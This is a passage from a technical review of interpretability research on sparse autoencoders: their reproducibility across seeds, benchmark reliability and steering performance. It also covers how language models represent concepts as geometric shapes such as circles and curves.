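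Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only clear cases in which one feature takes over completely, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is.

Absorption makes a feature's label misleading, and examples that strongly activate the feature can't reveal the problem because they leave out the cases where it should have been active but wasn't. An auditor who relied on a "deception" feature could miss a kind of deception that had its own feature.

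### Can a dictionary be useful without being canonical?

Leask and colleagues suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and using the one that suits the task. Their tests gave some support for this, since the best size for detecting a known property varied between datasets. On this view, a dictionary with combined features and gaps could still help people detect or change what a model represents. Experiments can test whether it does so better than simpler methods.

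Sparse dictionaries have so far mostly failed to improve detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods of probing activations for each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, then chose again with probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features included. An SAE probe was best on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on test data. It gave no average benefit when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. SAE probes also did worse than ordinary ones when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

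Readable features might still help researchers understand a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues used them to find misleading patterns and wrong labels, but simpler methods gave similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

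Kantamneni and colleagues cite an exception, in which removing dictionary features was the best way to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when few labelled examples were available. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about their study, leaves open whether future SAEs could have an advantage that current ones lack.

### Changing behaviour with dictionary features

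In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low.

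| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

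Using labelled examples to choose the feature greatly improved detection, which suggests that many of the published labels were poor. Even then, detection worked only about as well as counting words, and steering didn't improve. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post by topic. For each feature, they looked for a tag that predicted how often the feature was active in a post. They also favoured features with a direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, steering with these features came close to the AxBench result for LoRA but did worse than prompting. The measure of direct effect made only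 a modest difference, so good labels seem to have mattered more.

This is a real improvement, but the task was easier in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the features that best matched a tag, whereas AxBench supplied the concepts and required a feature for each one. Their result shows that some dictionary features work well for steering, but not that a dictionary contains a good feature for every concept one might want to change. The method also requires labelled data, which removes much of an SAE's advantage over probes.

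### What happens with random models?

Features could also be readable because of patterns in the text, rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the random models' features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features.

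The likely explanation is that even a random network gives each token a fairly consistent vector. An SAE can then learn a feature active only on "rugby", and a labeller will describe it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

However, features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high labelling score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that the feature reflects something the model learned.

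Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed every decoder direction at a random value. In another, they let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The second version nearly matched ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Directions kept near random | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
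| Fraction of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a thing and not others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These directions were only partly random and could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a completely different one. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Fully fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did worse at reconstruction, explaining 0.58 of the variance. They also scored lower at changing facts, but at one setting they matched ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts, with a score of 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance.

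Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. A dictionary can thus reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions they were built from. They present their results as a criticism of the tests used to evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

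### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Researchers usually compare SAEs with SAEBench, a collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the tests and recommended abandoning two.

One of the two tests starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the features most closely linked to gender. Chanin ran a version of this test on artificial activations with known directions, and included a perfect dictionary that contained the true directions and their exact strengths. The test ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

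The other test removes the features that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the model's activations still reveal the other categories. At its default setting, its score did not correlate with how closely an SAE matched the true directions. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell during training, as though training made the SAE worse.

The most reliable test was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison on their 113 datasets. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the score by only about 0.2%. But probing scores can saturate before an SAE recovers the true directions. On the artificial data, almost every trained SAE detected single known concepts with over 99% accuracy using 16 features, although the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

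The pragmatic approach depends on being able to tell which dictionary is better for a task. Chanin trained four similar variants of one design, each with three random seeds, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were measures of reconstruction alone. On nine others, the best variant was different for each seed, so a choice based on one training run per variant would depend mostly on the seed.

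## Why do repeated dictionary runs disagree, and can they be made to agree?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on an arbitrarily chosen number called the random seed. If a different seed gives a different dictionary, part of the description comes from the seed and not from the model. To measure how much, researchers train several dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the seed, and count the features the dictionaries share.

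### Counting shared features

Dictionary features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run needn't correspond to feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

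By this rule, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in another run, with a similarity of 0.10, was active on single characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful.

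Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature in one dictionary, what share of the other 95 contained a similar one. The average was about 75%, but few features were near the average. Just over half, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

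At the other extreme, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, matched fewer than 4% of features between seeds. They were mainly studying pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero to save memory.

| Study | Model | Training tokens | Test for a match | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 8 billion | same partner for encoder and decoder, both at 0.7 or more | 42% |
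| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 1 billion | any decoder direction at 0.7 or more | 75% on average |
| Borobia and colleagues | three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters | 1.5 million | each is the other's nearest neighbour, at 0.7 or more | 1.1% to 3.9% |

### Why the figures differ so much

In practice, the choice between one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbours hardly changes the measured agreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches either way, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Matching rules can still differ on individual features. Suppose one run has features for "French" and "Quebec", and both most resemble the other run's "French" feature, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.75. A rule that accepts any close feature counts both as matched, while a rule that requires mutual nearest neighbours counts only the first. *Stable and Steerable Sparse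 Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports several such measures side by side for the same dictionaries. A higher similarity threshold lowers agreement, but all three studies used 0.7.

The amount of training probably matters more. Both larger studies found that agreement rises as training continues, and Borobia and colleagues used less than a five-hundredth as much text as either. Another of their results suggests that their dictionaries were undertrained. Dictionaries for a model and for a lightly pruned copy of it often shared 50% to 80% of their features, far more than two dictionaries for the same model with different seeds. If the dictionaries for the model and its pruned copy started from the same seed, as the study's description suggests, many features may have stayed close to their starting values. Paulo and Belrose have a similar worry about a widely used set of published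 Gemma dictionaries, which all started from one seed. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in that set, and the shared seed may be part of the reason they matched.

More training doesn't remove the disagreement altogether. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The type of SAE also has a large effect. In GPT-2, a TopK SAE with 64 active features had 9.8% unstable features and explained 0.89 of the variance. An SAE with the older sparsity penalty and about as many active features had 0.3% unstable features but explained 0.83 of the variance. Dictionary size has less consistent effects. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less. When Gerasimov and colleagues made their dictionaries four times larger, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9%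 in one layer of GPT-2. An agreement figure therefore applies to one combination of model, layer and training method, and neither 30% nor 75% is a property of SAEs in general.

### Different axes in the same region

Unstable features might be harmless if the model makes little use of them. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction and passed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still had only a small effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions, much smaller than the effect of removing the stable ones.

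The two groups also have different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature was active on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one was active on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

A feature can fail to reappear even when the new dictionary still contains its information, because two runs can use different axes for the same space. Suppose one run learns three perpendicular directions, and another learns a direction midway between them. This direction lies within the space that the three span, but its similarity to each is only 0.58, so it fails the 0.7 test.

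Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions along which one run's unstable features varied, and found that these captured other runs' unstable features nearly as well. The unstable features also filled less of the space, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. But that is still a very large region, so an analyst who knows that two runs share it doesn't learn much about any one feature.

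Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that this mechanism can produce unstable features by itself. They built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionary runs found the other 80 directions almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They accept that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

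Their remedy is to pool features from several runs, merge near-duplicates, keep the features that reappear most often and briefly train the resulting dictionary. The trained dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. During training, some features drifted back towards less reproducible directions, so those directions apparently help somewhat with reconstruction.

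### When is a sparse description unique?

Even if runs learn the same directions, a canonical form needs each activation to have only one set of strengths for those directions. Mathematicians worked out conditions for this long before SAEs existed.

The simplest condition uses the *coherence* of a dictionary, $\mu$, which is the largest cosine similarity between any two of its directions, ignoring signs. If at most $K$ features are active at once, the strengths are unique whenever

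$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

To see why, suppose two different descriptions give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most $2K$ features whose contributions add up to zero. Let $c$ be the largest absolute strength among them. Along the direction of the feature with that strength, the other features can contribute at most $(2K-1)\mu c$ in total. This is less than $c$, so they can't cancel that feature's contribution, and two different descriptions can't give the same activation.

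$\mu$ must be below 0.2 with three active features and below about 0.01 with 50. The three arrows for "French", "Einstein" and "cookery" at 120° to one another have a coherence of 0.5, which is low enough for one active concept but not for two. If strengths can be negative, one unit each of French and Einstein gives the same activation as minus one unit of cookery.

Realistic dictionaries can't meet this condition. Among any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair has a similarity of at least 0.035, so the condition allows at most 14 active features, and the GPT-2 dictionaries had 64. But the condition is based on the worst possible combination of features, so a dictionary that fails it may still give unique descriptions of the activations that actually occur.

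The *restricted isometry property* is a less crude test. It requires that, for every list of strengths $z$ with at most $k$ entries that aren't zero,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the matrix of dictionary directions and $\delta$ is less than 1. In words, no small group of features can cancel out. If this holds for groups of $2K$ features, two descriptions with $K$ active features each can't give the same activation. The difficulty is checking it, since there are more than $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096.

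### One dictionary, two descriptions

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that agreeing on a dictionary isn't enough. They construct a dictionary for which any encoder has a rival that reconstructs every activation equally well, with no more active features than the sparsity limit allows, but makes different features active. The idea works in two dimensions. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Then

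$$(1.4,\,1.4) = 1.4\,(1,0)+1.4\,(0,1) = (0.8,0.6)+(0.6,0.8).$$

One encoder could use the first pair of features and another could use the second. Two analysts with identical dictionaries would then list completely different features for the same activation.

Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which two runs must produce nearly the same dictionary and strengths, apart from the order and signs of the features. Both runs must reconstruct the activations closely, and the restricted isometry property must hold for the groups of features that occur in the data. The features must also occur in varied combinations, so no two can always appear together.

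Based on this theory, they changed the TopK design in stages and called the result an identifiable SAE. They first allowed negative strengths, so that a direction and its opposite no longer need separate features. They then added a penalty on overlap between features that are likely to be active together. A further version replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, pairs of runs compared as follows:

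| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features | Difference in strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| With the overlap penalty too | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| With the refining encoder too | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs agree on roughly 23 of the 40 active features, and 0.63 means about 31. Most of the gain came from allowing negative strengths. Adding the penalty then reduced the overlap, though it helped when a standard search procedure chose the active features instead of the encoder. The refining encoder reconstructed activations best but chose less consistent features than plain TopK. The same encoder had made runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that runs trained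 on real activations get stuck in different solutions.

### Representational atoms

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the coherence condition to define a model's basic units, or *representational atoms*. Directions count as atoms if every activation is a sum of a few of them and they overlap little enough to be told apart. The paper measures overlap after rescaling the space so that the directions spread evenly over it.

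They give each dictionary two scores. *Fidelity* is the fraction of variance explained. *Stability* is the largest share $q$ for which

$$\mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q-1},$$

where a share $q$ of all pairs have an overlap of at most $\mu_q$, and a share $q$ of activations use at most $K_q$ units. The name is misleading in this context. Stability here means that the units within one dictionary can be told apart. It is calculated from a single run, so a high score is no evidence that another run would find the same units.

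Hu and colleagues prove that an SAE with separate thresholds for positive and negative strengths can exactly reconstruct activations made of atoms. The proof assumes the SAE already has the right directions, so it doesn't show that training would find them. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, this design scored 97% for fidelity and 99.8% for stability, compared with 89% and 39% for a TopK SAE with 50 active features.

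The TopK score is low mainly because TopK uses 50 features per activation. With that many active features, the overlap between any two directions must be below about 0.01, and about 37% of random pairs in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions meet that limit. A design can therefore raise its stability score just by using fewer features per activation. Even a score of 99.8% doesn't satisfy the theorem, whose condition must hold for every pair. With 221,000 directions, the remaining 0.2% is about 50 million pairs. The high fidelity may also be partly due to memorisation, since each of these dictionaries was trained on only 300,000 activations.

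Hu and colleagues then compared atoms with human concepts, using HowNet, a database in which experts describe words with basic units of meaning called *sememes*. For each of 2,135 sememes, they looked for the atom whose active entries best matched those that experts had labeled with it. Only about 1% of sememes needed only one atom. Most needed a combination of more than six from different layers, and these combinations matched much better than the best single atoms.

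They conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. The experiment only weakly supports this. HowNet has about 123,000 English entries, and the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had about 147,000 directions per layer, enough for every entry to have its own. Units that each cover a few words would also look like fine-grained parts of a concept. And the search added an atom only when it improved the match, so combinations could hardly do worse than single atoms.

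### Searching for the strengths

An SAE's encoder calculates all the strengths in one quick step, which is often inaccurate when features overlap. The older method of *sparse coding* has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the strengths that give the best balance between reconstruction and sparsity. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, use this to train dictionaries by repeating three steps:

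1. Keep the dictionary fixed and search for each activation's strengths, with a sparsity penalty.
2. Keep the features that this search made active, and recalculate their strengths without the penalty.
3. Keep the strengths fixed and adjust the directions, with a penalty on active features that point in very similar directions.

The second step corrects the shrinkage that a sparsity penalty causes.

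On artificial activations, the method recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some in which every SAE design did badly. Choi and colleagues also tried the search on SAEs they had already trained. For a small dictionary, it raised the correlation between the recovered and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. For the largest, where the SAE had learned mostly wrong directions, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. Better strengths therefore need to be used during training, because they can't fix a bad dictionary afterwards.

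The gains were smaller on two language models and two image models. Matched directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and their strengths had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best design on each measure. The method was no better than ordinary SAEs at using one or five features to detect known concepts in the language models. It also takes more computing, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

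One of their controls shows that near-duplicate features can inflate a dictionary's agreement score. When they left out the penalty on similar features, the dictionary for Pythia-160M contained 3,191 near-duplicates, and its agreement score rose from 0.81 to 0.84.

### Changing the model instead

If overlapping features cause the ambiguity, one could train the language model itself to keep them apart. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) aims for nearly perpendicular features, so that changing one would not affect the others. Barez and colleagues class training for sparse features, sparse weights, and sparse attention as interpretability by design.

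Lower overlap would make the strengths easier to determine, but training cannot remove the geometric limit on packing many directions into a few hundred dimensions. A dictionary for the retrained model also describes that model, not the original. This is fine for a developer who plans to deploy the retrained model, but an auditor who wants to know what an existing model has learned would have to show that the retraining preserved it.

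### Is a reproducible dictionary the model's own?

Agreement between runs doesn't settle this, because using the same seed every time would guarantee it.

The training objective can also push every run towards the same mistake. A sparsity penalty favours single units for combinations such as "blue square" when the dictionary has room for them, so the runs could agree perfectly on units that aren't atomic. The same penalty gave the most reproducible dictionaries in GPT-2.

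Some evidence suggests that agreement between runs reflects what a model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, most of the stable features disappeared, even though labels for the remaining features could still score well. Checking reproducibility therefore reveals a failure that labelling scores do not. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between runs were closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. But those activations were constructed as sums of a few directions, and real activations may not have that structure.

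Even if runs with different seeds agree, the researcher must still choose the dictionary size. Dictionaries of different sizes divide the same content differently, so a model could have a different reproducible description at each size.

Some concepts may have no single correct set of directions. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the circle lies in a plane, and any two non-parallel directions in that plane can describe it. Two runs could return different pairs that are both correct and agree only on the plane, so a canonical form might have to treat the whole plane as one unit.

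## What geometric shapes do concepts take inside a model?

If a model stored the days of the week along one direction, Monday would be at one end and Sunday at the other, although the two days are neighbours. A circle avoids this problem. With Monday at angle zero and each day 51.4° further round, the first three days are

$$\text{Monday}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{Tuesday}=(0.62,\,0.78),\quad \text{Wednesday}=(-0.22,\,0.97),$$

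and moving two days ahead always means rotating by 102.9°. The circle needs both coordinates. The first one alone is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and every other single direction also puts some days side by side that aren't neighbours in the week.

### Circles for days and months

A two-dimensional shape might just combine two simpler concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a representation *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Its example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of places. A circle doesn't split in this way. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be about 0.78 or −0.78, so the two aren't independent, and both are nonzero at most points.

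To find such shapes, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders that point in similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, three of the groups gave circles, one each for days, months and the years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They don't know why so few of the other high-scoring groups in GPT-2 had a clear meaning.

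They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 such questions right, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right despite its circles, so a model can have the shape without being able to do the arithmetic.

For the intervention, they fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved this point to the position of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

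This is good evidence that the model uses the circle to identify which day the question is about, but not that it adds by rotating the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that language models encode latitude, longitude and dates as directions, which together form rough maps and timelines. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models place numbers on a helix, which they use to add. If one turn of the helix covers ten numbers, a number's height gives its size and its angle gives its last digit. Adding 3 then means moving up and rotating by 108°.

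### Counting characters along a curve

Some texts, such as old emails and court rulings, start a new line before the current one exceeds a fixed number of characters. To predict these breaks, a model has to count characters, although its input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The model identifies "aluminum" as the next word, but the space, the word and the full stop need 10 more characters, so it correctly predicts a line break.

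Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Researchers call such a curve or surface a *manifold*. This one is one-dimensional, because one number gives the position along it, but it bends through six dimensions. A linear probe can still read the count from an early layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction.

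The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the one for another count, changing only those six dimensions, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions worsened predictions of line breaks much more than it worsened other predictions.

A curve is a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and putting all the counts on one line, which would take only one. On a line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their vectors between layers, which removes differences in length. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and neighbouring counts can still be distinguishable.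 Packing the curve into few dimensions makes it ripple. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, vectors for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and vectors for counts further apart still are slightly similar again.

### Rotating one curve against another

The model also needs the maximum line length. It stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, in the activations at the line breaks. Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, compare the two curves. Each head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and an earlier activation by another, and attends to the earlier token if the dot product of the results is large.

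A simplified version puts both quantities on a circle, with 2° for each character. A count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. If a head rotates counts by 16°, the two vectors coincide and their dot product is 1. For a count of 20, the rotated count and the width are 44° apart and the dot product is 0.72. The same rotation also aligns a count of 72 with a width of 80, so this head detects that eight characters are left whatever the line width. With a single dimension, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

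Something similar happens in Claude. The directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before a head's matrices act on them, and almost 1 afterwards when the count is slightly below the width. One head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 because its output is similar for both, so the model combines several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts.

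Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It stores the two in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranks a position with a line break above a position without one 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, even though the insertion did not make the line longer. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

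### What a sparse dictionary shows of a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through ten dictionary features. One was active when the count was between about 35 and 55, another between about 45 and 65, and so on, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two were active at a time, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. The ten features reconstructed the curve well, with slight kinks, but someone reading them one by one would miss that they represent a single quantity.

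In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curved shape. A small group of features can span the space that contains the shape, with all of them active for every point, or many features can each cover a small part of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE mixed the two and used more features than the shapes had dimensions. For calendar years, some features were active for one year in every ten, and others tracked the decade.

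Tiling is another reason dictionary runs can disagree, since one can tile the same circle in many equally good ways. Gurnee and colleagues call the tiling of the character curve canonical, and they found similar features in dictionaries of different sizes. That gives their claim some support for this curve, but Bhalla and colleagues' results make it unlikely that curves in general have a canonical tiling.

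Tiles of the same shape needn't point in similar directions, so the grouping method of Engels and colleagues can miss them. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together. They write $s_i=1$ if feature $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if it isn't, and fit the model

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active, and $J_{ij}$ for how two features affect each other once the other features are taken into account. Features that span a shape together have a positive $J_{ij}$. When features tile a shape, those covering different parts have a strongly negative $J_{ij}$, because when one is active the other usually isn't. Two features with a strongly positive or strongly negative $J_{ij}$ therefore probably belong to the same shape.

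In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three groups clearly, while similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, how often features are active together, worked about as well. Without labels, the method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because many features respond to several things, which makes the groups less distinct.

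### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside, where the model's activations rarely fall. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared straight-line steering with steering along the curve in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer at layer 28 of 32, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's output probabilities.

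Distances along the two curves matched closely. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

| Concept | Measured along the activation curve | Measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model's activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. On average, its outputs were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones as those from steering along the curve. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce the steps along the output curve. For days of the week, the resulting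 path matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

The method also works on surfaces. Llama can learn a 5-by-5 grid of words from a prompt that lists the words visited on a random walk across it. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the predicted position only horizontally, and steering along the other moved it only vertically.

### Is the week a ring or seven points?

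Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curve for days through only seven averages, so the fitting method determines the curve's shape between them. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that positions between the days are meaningful, because "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but for clock times it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

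They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction for early and late, outside the plane of the ring, changed it by one to two hours. Activations didn't fill the gaps between days on the ring even when the prompt left the day uncertain. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", they moved inwards from one of the two days.

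Wurgaft and colleagues probably saw smooth transitions because they steered so close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day of the week but changed quickly between days. In web text, the context shifted the activations for all seven days together, and seven clusters remained after they subtracted this shared shift.

The ring therefore seems to be seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are an easy case for this conclusion because their names are separate. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested continuous concepts such as colour, and they accept that low sensitivity near the days only suggests separate states.

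### Which angles mean something?

Shapes such as circles and right angles depend on how one measures lengths and angles, and a model's behaviour doesn't determine how to measure either. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes measuring them in the last layer so that the directions of *causally separable* concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

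To turn this into a formula, they assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one of these concepts says little about the other. This leads to the *causal inner product*, which replaces the dot product of two concept directions $u$ and $v$:

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v.$$

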